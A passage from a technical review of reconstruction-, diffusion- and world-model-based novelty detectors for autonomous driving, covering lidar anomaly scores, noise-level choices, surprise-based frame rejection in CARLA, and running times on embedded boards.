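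Their reconstruction branch rebuilds features instead of distances. A pretrained network describes each small cube of space by a list of numbers, and a decoder tries to reproduce the list from six typical patterns learned from normal scans, much like a memory module. Subtracting the reconstruction leaves a residual $r$ with 384 numbers. Instead of adding up their squares, the branch computes

$$s=(r-\mu)^{T}(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1}(r-\mu)$$

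where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the residuals on normal data, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, here a tenth of the average variance. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, applied to the residual instead of the code.

Suppose the residual has two numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.04 on normal data, and a correlation of 0.9. A residual of (0.3, 0.3) has a squared size of 0.18 but is fairly ordinary, because the two numbers usually rise together. A residual of (0.2, −0.2) has a squared size of 0.08 but is more unusual, because the two numbers rarely move in opposite directions. The formula gives the first a score of 2.25 and the second a score of 10, so the smaller residual gets the higher score.

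The branch next averages each score with the scores of matching points in up to four earlier scans, allowing for the vehicle's movement, and then with the scores of nearby points. It also checks whether features of that type normally occur in such surroundings. The last step corrects scores along surfaces. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of each step on the validation set of Spotting the Unexpected (STU), a lidar dataset of real road hazards and deliberately placed objects, such as chairs and surfboards. The false positive rate is again measured at 95% detection.

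| Score | Average precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of residual only | 0.689 | 9.84% |
| With covariance | 0.761 | 1.94% |
| With earlier scans | 0.836 | 0.85% |
| With nearby points | 0.840 | 0.70% |
| With check against surroundings | 0.845 | 0.70% |
| With surface corrections | 0.851 | 0.69% |

Each scan has about 69,000 background points, judging by the false positive counts reported for normal scenes. The simple error would wrongly flag about 6,800 of these points per scan and the full score about 480. Covariance and earlier scans provide most of the improvement. The simple error still has a respectable average precision, but it benefits from features pretrained on labelled classes and from artificial anomalies that the decoder was trained to reconstruct badly.

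### With and without reconstruction

The class-based branch learns from labelled normal scans and from artificial anomalies. In joint training, it uses the reconstruction score to give more weight to poorly reconstructed points.

| Detector | Average precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Class-based branch, trained separately | 0.639 | 0.85% |
| Class-based branch, trained jointly | 0.833 | 0.54% |
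| Reconstruction branch, trained jointly | 0.848 | 0.31% |
| Both branches combined | 0.885 | 0.08% |
| Combined, with points grouped into objects | 0.900 | 0.08% |

The rise from 0.639 to 0.833 overstates what reconstruction adds. The separate class-based branch had reached 0.873 earlier in training, but then got worse while the guided branch improved slightly. Stopping early would have left the separate branch ahead. Reconstruction apparently kept training stable, which is useful, but early stopping might have achieved much the same.

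The case for combining the branches is stronger. With each branch set to flag 0.1% of background points, the reconstruction branch found at least one point on 249 of the 678 objects that the class-based branch missed entirely, while the class-based branch found 68 of the 497 that the reconstruction branch missed. Both branches missed 429 objects.

### Detectors that use class predictions

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use no reconstruction. For every known class, their network has one output for the class and another for points that don't belong to it. The score is

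$$w\,\log\frac{\text{sum over all outputs}}{\text{sum over known-class outputs}}$$

after taking the exponential of each output. If the known classes account for 9 parts in 10, the logarithm is 0.11, and if they account for 2 in 10, it is 1.61. The learned weight $w$ corrects for the fact that road and buildings supply far more training points than, say, bicycles. Without this weight, average precision on the STU validation set fell from 0.742 to 0.587. The artificial anomalies are bumps raised from the road surface, a technique that Jiang and colleagues adopted.

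The next table gives average precision for individual points on STU. COVAL, another 2026 detector, scores points by a learned anomaly output, but it is trained partly by reconstructing hidden parts of the scene.

| Detector | Uses reconstruction | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | No | 0.069 | 0.052 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | No | 0.742 | 0.613 |
| Jiang and colleagues, reconstruction branch | Yes | 0.851 | – |
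| COVAL | In training only | 0.890 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, full system | Yes | 0.900 | – |

The scores of 0.900 and 0.613 are not comparable, because the test set has different drives with hidden labels, and Neural Distribution Prior scored 0.129 lower on the test set than on the validation set. On the validation set, Jiang and colleagues also used earlier scans, while the other methods used one scan at a time. Their reconstruction score from a single scan, with covariance, was 0.761, only slightly above Neural Distribution Prior's score.

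The results look worse when counted by whole objects than by points. The full system correctly outlined 1,531 objects, about 66% of those labelled, and produced 331 false ones in 1,960 scans. The reconstruction branch alone correctly outlined 1,387 and produced 479 false ones. Some of these false objects may be real hazards with a poor outline, since a detection counts only if it overlaps the labelled object by more than half. At ten scans a second, the full system would still produce between one and two false objects every second, so a car would have to confirm a detection over several scans before braking.

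## Diffusion models and world models as detectors

A world model learns to predict the next observation from earlier ones and from the car's own steering and braking, and a poor prediction counts as a sign of novelty. With lidar, this makes checking each scan against earlier ones, which is how a detection is confirmed over several scans, part of the detector. A diffusion model usually works on single images. It learns to remove noise from normal images, so a detector can add noise to a frame, remove it and measure what has changed. Both models are learned priors, and engineers can train them on far more varied data than they can the small autoencoders in most driving tests.

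### Choosing the noise level

To score a frame $x$, the detector makes a noisy copy, and a trained network $D$, the denoiser, estimates the clean frame from it. The score is the average squared error over many draws of the noise:

$$s(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert D(\alpha x+\beta\varepsilon)-x\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets how much of the frame remains. The noise takes the place of an autoencoder's short code by destroying information that the denoiser then has to fill in from what it learned in training.

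A small calculation shows which information that is. Take $\alpha=1$, and suppose a scene detail follows a bell curve around its average, with standard deviation $v$. The best possible denoiser keeps a fraction $v^2/(v^2+\beta^2)$ of the noisy value's deviation from the average. The table compares scene layout ($v=0.3$) with fine road texture ($v=0.03$).

| Noise $\beta$ | Layout kept | Texture kept |
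|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.4% |

At the lowest noise level, the denoiser reproduces nearly everything in the frame, including anything unfamiliar. At a noise level of 0.1, it keeps the layout but replaces most of the texture with an average one, so an unfamiliar surface produces an error but an unfamiliar layout mostly doesn't. At 0.5, it loses most of the layout as well, and even familiar frames get large errors. Detecting a crate on the road requires noise strong enough to hide the crate but weak enough to preserve the road around it.

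*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of noise level affects detection. On Road Anomaly, the set of 60 web images, reconstruction error had an average precision of 0.525 at the faintest noise level and 0.846 at the best one. Finding the best level required labelled anomalies, which an engineer with only normal data wouldn't have.

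### Diffusion on street scenes

Galesso and colleagues consider driving images too large for a diffusion model to process directly, so they apply the model to the features that a segmentation network extracts from each small square of the image. They avoid the usual U-Net because it processes neighbouring squares together and can therefore reconstruct what an unfamiliar square should contain from the squares around it. In their examples, the U-Net gave high scores along the edge of an unfamiliar object and low ones inside it. A network that processes each square separately raised average precision on Road Anomaly from 0.673 to 0.847.

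Their score doesn't need a finished reconstruction. The network estimates the noise $\varepsilon$ that the detector added, and the score depends only on whether the estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ points in the right direction:

$$s=-\frac{\hat\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon}{\lVert\hat\varepsilon\rVert\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert}$$

The score is −1 for a perfect estimate of the true noise and 0 for an estimate at right angles to it. Computing the score takes one pass through the network per noise level. It reached 0.867 on Road Anomaly at the lowest noise level, so the choice of noise matters much less.

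The full system averages the scores from 25 noise levels, giving stronger noise more weight, and adds the segmentation network's own uncertainty. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, it had an average precision of 0.908 and a false positive rate of 8.4%. This was far better than image resynthesis, though newer detectors that don't use reconstruction have scored higher. On the obstacle track, its average precision was only 0.643. Galesso and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid of squares, which works better for large objects such as cows than for small boxes.

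### When unfamiliar images are easier to restore

Even at a well-chosen noise level, a diffusion model may rebuild an unfamiliar image as well as a familiar one, or better. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, published in November, prove that this can happen with a perfect denoiser, so it isn't only a sign of poor training. They split the difference in average error into two parts:

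$$E_{\text{unfamiliar}}-E_{\text{familiar}}=(U_{\text{unfamiliar}}-U_{\text{familiar}})+M$$

Each $U$ is the error that would remain if a denoiser had been trained on that kind of image, so it measures how hard the images are to restore. $M$ is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on the unfamiliar images, so it can't be negative. Suppose $U$ is 0.010 for street scenes and 0.004 for blank walls, and $M$ is 0.003. The street-scene denoiser then has an error of 0.007 on the walls, which is lower than its error of 0.010 on streets.

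A test on real images used denoisers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and applied them to SVHN's house numbers. The house numbers were so much easier to restore that $M$ made up only 18% to 51% of the difference, and the house numbers had the lower error. This is the complexity bias again, and the formula shows when it gives unfamiliar images the lower error.

An unfamiliar image can also be easy to restore because it lies between two familiar kinds. Suppose a single number gives the road's brightness, and the training roads are half dark asphalt at 0.2 and half snow at 0.8. Under very heavy noise, the input carries almost no information about the original road, so the denoiser returns about 0.5. Both familiar roads then have a squared error of about 0.09, while an unfamiliar grey road at 0.5 has an error close to zero. Under faint noise, the grey road correctly has the larger error, because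 the denoiser recovers asphalt and snow almost exactly but shifts grey towards one or the other.

### The sensitivity signal in DUO

The denoiser reacts more strongly to a small change in the grey road than in the other two. With noise of 0.1, raising the noisy input from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the output from 0.50 to about 0.59, because snow becomes the more likely answer. The same change near 0.2 barely moves the output. For a model with two such groups, Javid and colleagues prove that unfamiliar inputs between the groups have greater uncertainty than familiar ones at every noise level, including levels where reconstruction error ranks them as more familiar.

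DUO measures this reaction inside the denoiser, at a layer before the output, because later layers can cancel it. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, forwards and backwards, and records how the layer's values change. The sensitivity score adds up the strength of the three strongest patterns in those changes. DUO then combines it with reconstruction error:

$$S=\gamma z_R+(1-\gamma)z_J$$

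where $z_R$ and $z_J$ are the reconstruction and sensitivity scores in standard deviations from their averages on familiar images. DUO sets the weight $\gamma$ without unfamiliar images. To choose the layer, it uses rotated and flipped copies of familiar ones.

The main test used four datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, with each in turn as the familiar one. Over the twelve pairings, DUO's average AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, the best earlier method. DUO's results varied widely between pairings. It reached 0.986 with CIFAR-10 as familiar and SVHN's house numbers as novel, but 0.544 with CIFAR-100 as familiar and CelebA's faces as novel, where an older method called DiffPath had 0.887. Although squared error failed on house numbers, DDPM-OOD, an earlier detector also based on reconstruction, had an AUROC of 0.944 on the same CIFAR-10 test.

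None of the image datasets shows driving. The other image datasets were TinyImageNet, ImageNet-64, LSUN, iSUN, textures, microscope images, and human and animal faces at 256 by 256 pixels. A further experiment used planned movements from a reinforcement-learning collection. Like earlier tests on whole images, these provide little evidence about detecting a small obstacle in an ordinary street.

DUO needs 197 passes through the network for each image, which takes 0.28 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames a second records eight more frames. Javid and colleagues measured 9.48 seconds for EigenScore, also on an A100.

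### Surprise in a world model

In *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023) describe how a world model could detect anomalies. They define a world model as one that compresses observations into a latent state, predicts how an action will change that state, and can decode the state back into an observation. One model can therefore supply a reconstruction error, a prediction error, an estimate of uncertainty and a latent-space score. They expect reconstruction to suit strange objects and scenes, and prediction to suit strange behaviour, such as a car that suddenly swerves.

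The paper is a proposal and reports no detection results. It warns that large datasets of real driving contain unlabelled anomalies, which the model would learn as normal. A prediction also can't be compared with the real frame until that frame arrives.

World models that keep a latent state can measure surprise without comparing pixels. The usual formula is

$$\text{surprise}_t=\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\right)$$

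Here $h_t$ summarises earlier frames and actions, $x_t$ is the new observation and $z_t$ is the latent state. The distribution $p$ is the model's prediction of $z_t$ before it receives $x_t$, and $q$ is its estimate afterwards.

Suppose $z_t$ has only two values, "lane clear" and "vehicle in lane", and the model predicts a clear lane with probability 0.9. If the new frame raises that to 0.95, the surprise is about 0.02. If a car cuts in and the probability of a vehicle becomes 0.95, the surprise is about 2.0. A familiar car can therefore cause high surprise if its arrival was hard to predict. A crate that has been in view for several seconds may cause little surprise, because the history $h_t$ already includes it. If the encoder maps the crate to "lane clear", the crate adds no surprise.

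### Tests of world models on driving data

Bogdoll, Ollick and colleagues (2024), in *UMAD*, followed up the proposal with MUVO, a world model that takes camera and lidar data and was trained on normal CARLA driving. They generated 16 CARLA scenarios with an unexpected object or animal on the road, scored every pixel, and compared the results with those of a memory autoencoder. Some of the figures below are calculated from the paper's relative improvements.

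| Method | Average precision | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory autoencoder, squared error | 0.064 | 90% |
| MUVO, squared error | 0.070 | 78% |
| MUVO, perceptual difference | 0.109 | 33% |
| MUVO, best results with automatic masks | 0.189 | 57% |
| MUVO, best results with perfect masks | 0.299 | 17% |

Replacing the autoencoder with MUVO, a world model, helped only slightly, and MUVO had also been trained on far more frames. Comparing the images by a recognition network's features instead of by raw pixels helped much more. Both comparisons use MUVO's reconstruction of the current frame, so its ability to predict future frames doesn't explain the gain.

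The masks divide the image into objects, and UMAD gives every pixel in a mask the mask's average score. This raised average precision, but it also raised the false positive rate when the masks were automatic. A mask that merges an obstacle with the road around it would lower the obstacle's score, which may explain the missed pixels.

There seems to be no published 2026 test of a large driving world model, such as Wayve's GAIA-1, as a novelty detector on real camera frames. In the closest work, Pavuluri and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2, a general video model. The model ranked clips from a single driving dataset little better than chance.

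*Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Jaiswal, 2026) uses no images. Its small model takes the positions and speeds of up to 21 road users over 2.5 seconds and predicts a latent summary of the next 2.5 seconds. The model's surprise score picked out complex scenarios with an average precision of 0.512, compared with 0.436 by chance and 0.489 for a network with random weights. Training therefore added only 0.023, and the ranking included the scenarios used for training. The most surprising category was stopping at a traffic light with no car ahead, while scenes near several pedestrians were among the least surprising. The score appears to measure how hard the next few seconds are to predict rather than how dangerous they are.

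Outside driving, Hristov and colleagues found that giving a world model the wrong action raised its prediction error, as it should. But changes in appearance also had large effects on the error. Freezing a video on one frame could raise it above the original clip's error, and changing the colour throughout could lower it below that level. A detector based on this error might therefore rate a camera with a colour fault as more normal than a working one.

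### Rejecting surprising inputs in CARLA

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (December 2025), Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues used the score to change what the car did. Their driving experiments used DreamerV3, a world model that combines a VAE with a recurrent network and trains a driving policy on its own predictions. They simulated random pixel noise, glare, unstable contrast or brightness, partly blocked images, colour fringes and delayed frames. The tasks involved a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road.

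With several sensors, the system uses the combination with the lowest surprise and ignores the remaining sensors. Testing every combination of seven inputs would take 127 trials per step, so the system uses a quicker search that performed about as well. Missing inputs also raise surprise, so the model was trained with inputs randomly removed to reduce this effect.

When up to five inputs failed, the ordinary agent's driving score often fell to around zero or below. The agent that selected its inputs lost much less. It also did better than an agent that was trained with missing inputs but couldn't choose which inputs to ignore. This suggests that the surprise score helped, not just the training. Delayed frames lowered every agent's score.

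The test always left at least one input intact. Several inputs were bird's-eye views of the road and its vehicles, drawn by the simulator. A real car would have to construct these views from its own sensors, which could fail together.

When the system has only one input, it uses reconstruction error to decide whether to use each frame. It clears the model's history before computing this error, and rejects a frame whose error is more than five standard deviations above the normal average. The policy then acts on the model's prediction of the current state until an acceptable frame arrives. On the four-lane road, this agent had the highest score for every type of corruption. Increasing the share of corrupted frames generally did more harm than increasing the strength of the corruption.

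Five standard deviations is a strict threshold. If the errors followed the Gamma distribution from SelfOracle's example, the threshold would be 2.3 times the mean error, and about one normal frame in 14,000 would exceed it. By the dilution formula, a small obstacle would almost never raise a frame's error that far.

That may be fortunate, because rejecting the frame is the wrong response to an obstacle. If a fallen load filled enough of the view to exceed the threshold, the car would discard the frames that showed it and keep driving as if the road were empty, as it had predicted. At 50 km/h, it would travel 14 metres every second. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that the car could pull over while it is relying on predictions, but such a monitor would still need another way to tell a broken camera from a blocked road.

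They also applied rejection to Cosmos Predict 2.5, a large diffusion-based video world model, but only on video of a robot pouring. Rejecting corrupted frames raised an overall quality score for the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810. This shows that the method can work with a diffusion model, but it doesn't show that the method improves driving.

### What an action adds to a detection rate

In a detection rate, a missed glare frame counts as an error even if the car would still have steered correctly, and a false alarm counts as one error whether the car ignores it or brakes hard in traffic. A driving score instead depends on the consequences of each mistake and on whether the response works. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls detection without a timely and available response "diagnostic evidence, not protection evidence". It recommends reporting failed handovers and unnecessary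 interventions alongside missed detections.

A driving score doesn't show why the car did well. Zollicoffer and colleagues report their CARLA results as rewards, not collision counts, and don't report how often their system rejected clean frames or accepted corrupted ones. A score could improve because the detector is accurate, or because the world model's predictions are good enough that rejecting a clean frame does little harm. Reporting these error rates alongside the rewards would help separate the two explanations.

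Some systems use the score without raising an alarm. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) adjusts the confidence of a network that predicts from camera images whether a system will stay safe. The method measures a world model's reconstruction error over recent frames and the uncertainty of its predictions, then uses both to set a temperature, a number that divides the network's raw output. A temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 95% into 81%. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) made a simulated robot arm avoid plans if a VAE reconstructed their predicted states poorly. This brought rope, cloth and loose grains closer to their target shapes, but giving the error too much weight made the results worse again.

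### Broader training data

A model trained on many cities and kinds of weather should raise fewer false alarms in a new place, but it may also reconstruct more hazards. Both effects follow from the denoising formula. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If some visual detail has a standard deviation of 0.1 in a narrow training set, the denoiser keeps 20% of it. It would keep 80% if the detail's standard deviation were 0.4, as it might be in a broad training set.

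If a new frame differs from the average by 0.3 in that detail, this adds 0.058 to the squared error under the narrow prior and 0.0036 under the broad one, a sixteenth as much. The smaller error is useful when the detail belongs to an unfamiliar shop front, but it is dangerous when the detail belongs to a crate. A larger model that learns which details normally occur together might reconstruct the shop front and still fail to reconstruct the crate, so a broad prior doesn't inevitably reduce sensitivity to the crate.

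No driving study seems to have measured this trade-off. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement, on medical images, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*. Their detector measures how a diffusion model's noise estimates change as noise is added, without reconstructing the image. They changed only the diffusion model's training data and kept the same detection task, finding unfamiliar classes of blood cell.

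| Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ImageNet (general photographs) | 0.597 |
| The blood-cell dataset itself | 0.886 |
| A larger set of tissue images | 0.896 |
| Several medical datasets combined | 0.775 |

General photographs made a poor prior, and a mixture of medical images made a somewhat better but still poor one. But the larger tissue dataset worked slightly better than the blood cells themselves, so more data helped when it was consistent. AUROC doesn't show whether the broader models missed more unfamiliar cells or raised more false alarms.

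Researchers could adapt the experiment to driving by training three copies of the same model, one on video from a single city, one on video from ten cities and one on general video. They would set each copy's threshold using footage held out from its training data, then count false alarms in a city none of the copies had seen and misses on a fixed set of road obstacles.

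## Running time and memory on embedded hardware

A car keeps moving while its computer calculates a novelty score, and the detector has to share that computer's processor with the driving networks. Most published timings for reconstruction detectors come from desktop machines. Most of the embedded timings come from a group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, which used small hobby boards.

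### From milliseconds to metres

The delay before an alarm depends on the frame period $T$ (the time between camera frames), the time $c$ needed to score one frame, and the number $n$ of unfamiliar frames needed to trigger the alarm. If the detector keeps up with the camera, the alarm comes

$$t=(n-1)T+c$$

after the camera captures the first unfamiliar frame. If $c$ is longer than $T$, the detector has to skip frames, and the delay grows to about $nc$.

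Scoring time matters far more once it exceeds the frame period $T$. Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second. Its camera records 20 frames a second, so $T$ is 50 ms, and its detector raises an alarm after ten unfamiliar frames. If each score takes 40 ms, the alarm comes after 490 ms, when the car has travelled 16 metres. Cutting the scoring time to 20 ms would save only 0.7 metres. But if each score takes 100 ms, the alarm comes after a full second and 33 metres. The car needs another 71 metres to brake at 0.8 g, so the slower scoring increases the total distance from 87 metres to 104.

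### Reconstruction on a desktop graphics card

Cai and Koutsoukos timed their CARLA detectors on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card. The table gives the median times for the braking system's distance network and for the detectors. Deep SVDD has no decoder and processes each frame once.

| Network | Time per frame |
|---|---|
| Distance network | 3.9 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 2.2 ms |
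| VAE, 5 reconstructions | 18.7 ms |
| VAE, 10 reconstructions | 37.4 ms |
| VAE, 20 reconstructions | 75.2 ms |

Deep SVDD takes a similar time to the driving networks and much less time than the braking system's 50 ms frame period. The paper describes the VAE the same way, but with 20 reconstructions the VAE takes one and a half times the frame period. With ten, it takes three quarters of the period and almost ten times as long as the distance network.

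Each reconstruction adds about 3.75 ms, which suggests that the program ran them one at a time. Graphics cards can often process several images together, so some of this time may be avoidable.

The paper's alarm delays are measured in camera frames and exclude computing time. Increasing the number of reconstructions from 5 to 20 made the alarm 1.4 frames (69 ms) earlier, but each score took 57 ms longer to compute. The slower version would also have to skip a third of the frames. If it still needed about 18 scored frames, its alarm would come after roughly 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for the version with 5 reconstructions.

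### The decoder on a Raspberry Pi

Feng and colleagues moved three detectors to a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small hobby computer. They then added an Edge TPU, a Google accelerator that connects by USB and works with 8-bit integers. To use it, they had to quantise the networks, which means rounding their 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones:

$$q=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}+z\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original number, $q$ is the integer, and the scale $s$ and zero point $z$ are constants chosen from typical data. In one branch of the optical-flow VAE, $s$ is about 0.0161 and $z$ is 13, so a value of 0.51 becomes the integer 45, which converts back to 0.516. If the integers run from −128 to 127, values below about −2.28 or above about 1.84 are clipped. This could weaken a novelty score, because unfamiliar frames may produce the most extreme values.

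The next table gives the total time per score and the memory size of each detector.

| Detector | 32-bit, Pi alone | Memory | 8-bit, with Edge TPU | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction VAE (variant) | 346.5 ms | 101.0 MB | 492.0 ms | 25.5 MB |
| Beta-VAE, encoder only | 230.5 ms | 14.3 MB | 20.6 ms | 3.7 MB |
| Optical-flow VAE, one flow field | 149.4 ms | 8.7 MB | 58.3 ms | 2.4 MB |

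The accelerator made the beta-VAE 11 times faster but the reconstruction VAE 42% slower. Most of the decoder's layers could not run on the Edge TPU, so they ran on the Pi. Sending intermediate results back over USB 2.0 used up the time saved on the encoder. In the motorway example, the 8-bit reconstruction VAE would raise its alarm after 4.9 seconds and 164 metres, compared with 16 metres for the 8-bit beta-VAE.

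Some of this difference comes from the conversion software, which could not handle the pooling layers that link the original VAE's encoder and decoder. Feng and colleagues removed those layers, which made another layer much larger and more than doubled the model's size from 47.2 MB. The gap was much smaller on a workstation with an Intel Xeon processor, where the original VAE needed 12.7 ms per score and the beta-VAE 7.2 ms. An accelerator that could run the whole decoder might narrow the gap on embedded hardware too.

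Quantisation made all three detectors slightly less accurate. Feng and colleagues show the losses in a chart and acknowledge that their own detector lost more than image classifiers usually do. For comparison, they cite a classifier whose accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.5%.

Simplifying the optical-flow detector for the Pi weakened it much more. The full version uses six flow fields and takes about half a second per score on the Pi, so the simplified version uses one and takes 58 ms. In tests on hazardous motion, one field had less than half the precision of six. The simplified version can process 17 frames a second only if the Pi and the accelerator do nothing else.

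### Stopping a small robot

In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested a detector on a moving Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot from the Duckietown teaching platform. The robot had a Raspberry Pi 3B+ and no accelerator. It used conventional image processing five times a second to follow its lane, while an encoder-only beta-VAE scored the latest camera frame. The robot stopped its motors when the score exceeded the 80th percentile of scores for familiar images.

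In each of 40 runs, the robot drove towards an obstacle placed 70 cm away. It stopped in time in 35 runs and hit the obstacle in the other five. The median gap across all 40 runs was 14.5 cm. In each of the five collisions, at least one image taken before impact scored above the threshold, but the result came too late for the robot to stop.

The detector took a median of 0.542 seconds per score (the paper prints "542sec", evidently meaning milliseconds), so it scored only about one in 16 camera frames. If an obstacle appears just after the detector has taken a frame, the detector can't flag it until it has finished scoring that frame and the next one, which takes 1.08 seconds at the median speed. Before the five collisions, the last two scores together took between 1.3 and 2.5 seconds. Running the detector accounted for most of the delay between the obstacle entering the danger zone and the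 robot stopping. Passing images and motor commands between programs took very little time.

Yuhas and colleagues suspect that the operating system slowed the detector because it did not guarantee it processor time by a deadline. The load from other programs probably contributed. Feng and colleagues measured 230 ms for a similar encoder on the same model of Raspberry Pi, less than half the time measured on the robot. The networks and set-ups differed, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much sharing a processor slows the detector.

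The threshold also makes the success rate harder to interpret, because it flags one in five familiar images. The robot computed about seven scores per run, so if false alarms were independent, about 79% of runs would include at least one. The score probably responded to the obstacles, since 20 of the 35 successful stops were within 20 cm of the obstacle and only two came before it entered the danger zone. But on an empty track, this threshold would stop the robot about every 2.7 seconds. Lowering the threshold further would prevent some collisions but cause more unnecessary stops.

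### Smaller images and smaller networks

In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) looked for ways to shorten the response time without losing much accuracy. They ran a beta-VAE and an optical-flow detector on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, which has a small graphics processor, and on a Raspberry Pi 4B with an Edge TPU. They recorded images on a Duckietown track and digitally added rain, snow or brightness changes.

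The search for the best way to prepare the images used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far. The table shows the harmonic mean of the beta-VAE's AUROCs for rain and brightness.

| Input image | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels wide, colour (original) | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| 212 pixels wide, grey | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| 86 pixels wide, grey | 0.813 | 0.834 |
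| 29 pixels wide, grey | 0.802 | 0.817 |

Shrinking the image from 150,528 values to 841, the smallest size, lowered the 32-bit result by only 0.029. Quantisation improved some results, possibly because the researchers recalibrated the detector afterwards. However, it reduced the optical-flow detector's accuracy from 0.997 to 0.979 at its original size and from 0.942 to 0.904 with the smallest images.

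Shrinking an image can also make one kind of novelty undetectable. With colour images 26 pixels wide, the beta-VAE had an AUROC of 0.823 for brightness but 0.5, or chance level, for rain. Small obstacles would presumably be hidden too, but the study tested only changes that affect the whole scene.

Overall, the method cut the beta-VAE's response time by 37.5% and lowered its AUROC by 3.5%. It cut the optical-flow detector's response time by 51.2% and lowered its AUROC by 0.7%. If computing a score takes 100 ms, a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time, and a 37.5% cut would shorten that distance by about a metre. The original optical-flow detector could process 20 frames a second on the Jetson Nano if nothing else was running, and took 121 ms per score on the Pi 4B's main processor.

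Using fewer bits did not always save time. On the Jetson's graphics processor, the 16-bit beta-VAE was mostly slower than the 32-bit one, probably because of the time spent converting numbers. The Edge TPU could not run the beta-VAE's activation function, and the replacement, a ReLU, can't output negative numbers. The encoder normally outputs the logarithm of each variance, which is usually negative, so the researchers had to retrain it to output the variances directly.

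Removing part of the network is another option. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, trained a smaller VAE encoder to imitate a larger one. They timed both on the Jetson Nano's main processor because another network might be using the graphics processor. Removing half of the units in each layer cut the running time from 131.8 to 54.3 ms and the size from 12.4 to 4.37 MB. But the AUROC fell considerably, from 0.97 to about 0.86 for rain and from 0.88 to about 0.80 for unfamiliar backgrounds, although the paper describes performance as preserved.

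### Sharing a processor with an object detector

In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) ran a novelty detector and the object detector YOLOv7-tiny on the same Jetson Nano, where the two networks had to take turns on the graphics processor. The system braked if YOLOv7-tiny detected a hazard or the novelty detector flagged an unfamiliar image. If a network missed its deadline, the system discarded its result, so a late detection could not trigger braking.

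They tested the system on CARLA images with added rain and chose the settings that minimised

$$\text{risk}=3\,P(\text{missed hazard})+P(\text{unnecessary braking})$$

The weight of 3 reflects their assumption that a head-on collision is worse than being hit from behind.

| System | Frames per second | YOLO image width | Novelty image width | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO alone | 4 | 192 | – | 0.634 |
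| YOLO and beta-VAE | 3 | 384 | 16 | 0.274 |
| YOLO and beta-VAE | 4 | 160 | 64 | 0.210 |

At four frames a second, adding the beta-VAE lowered the risk by 0.423 without using more processor time, although YOLO had to be run on smaller images. The paper reports this as a 42.3% reduction, but relative to the original risk it is 67%. The researchers found no workable settings at five frames a second. Even at four frames a second, a car travelling at 120 km/h would move more than eight metres between frames.

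The beta-VAE always gave a lower risk than a detector based on reconstruction error, because the reconstruction detector missed too many deadlines. This is the most direct evidence that the decoder's running time can outweigh its benefit when the processor is shared.

The system could still be unpleasant or unsafe to drive despite its low risk. Most of the remaining risk came from unnecessary braking. A system that braked on every frame would never miss a hazard, and its risk would equal the share of frames without one. The paper doesn't give this figure for comparison. It also treats the results for successive frames as independent, although rain that confuses the detectors in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

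### From hobby boards to cars

The times measured on these boards can't be applied directly to cars. Newer boards are much faster. The $399 Jetson Orin Nano used in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on traffic-sign recognition, can perform up to 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 4 trillion for the Edge TPU. According to the paper, the Orin Nano has more nominal computing power than production traffic-sign systems.

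But a car's computer also has more to process. Feng and colleagues used images of 120 by 160 pixels, while a 1920-by-1080 camera image has 108 times as many. A convolutional network's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, and a car may have several cameras. The hobby-board tests are more useful for showing that decoders take a lot of computation, accelerators may not support every layer, and other programs can delay a score. The problem is larger for diffusion detectors, which can need many passes through the network for each image.

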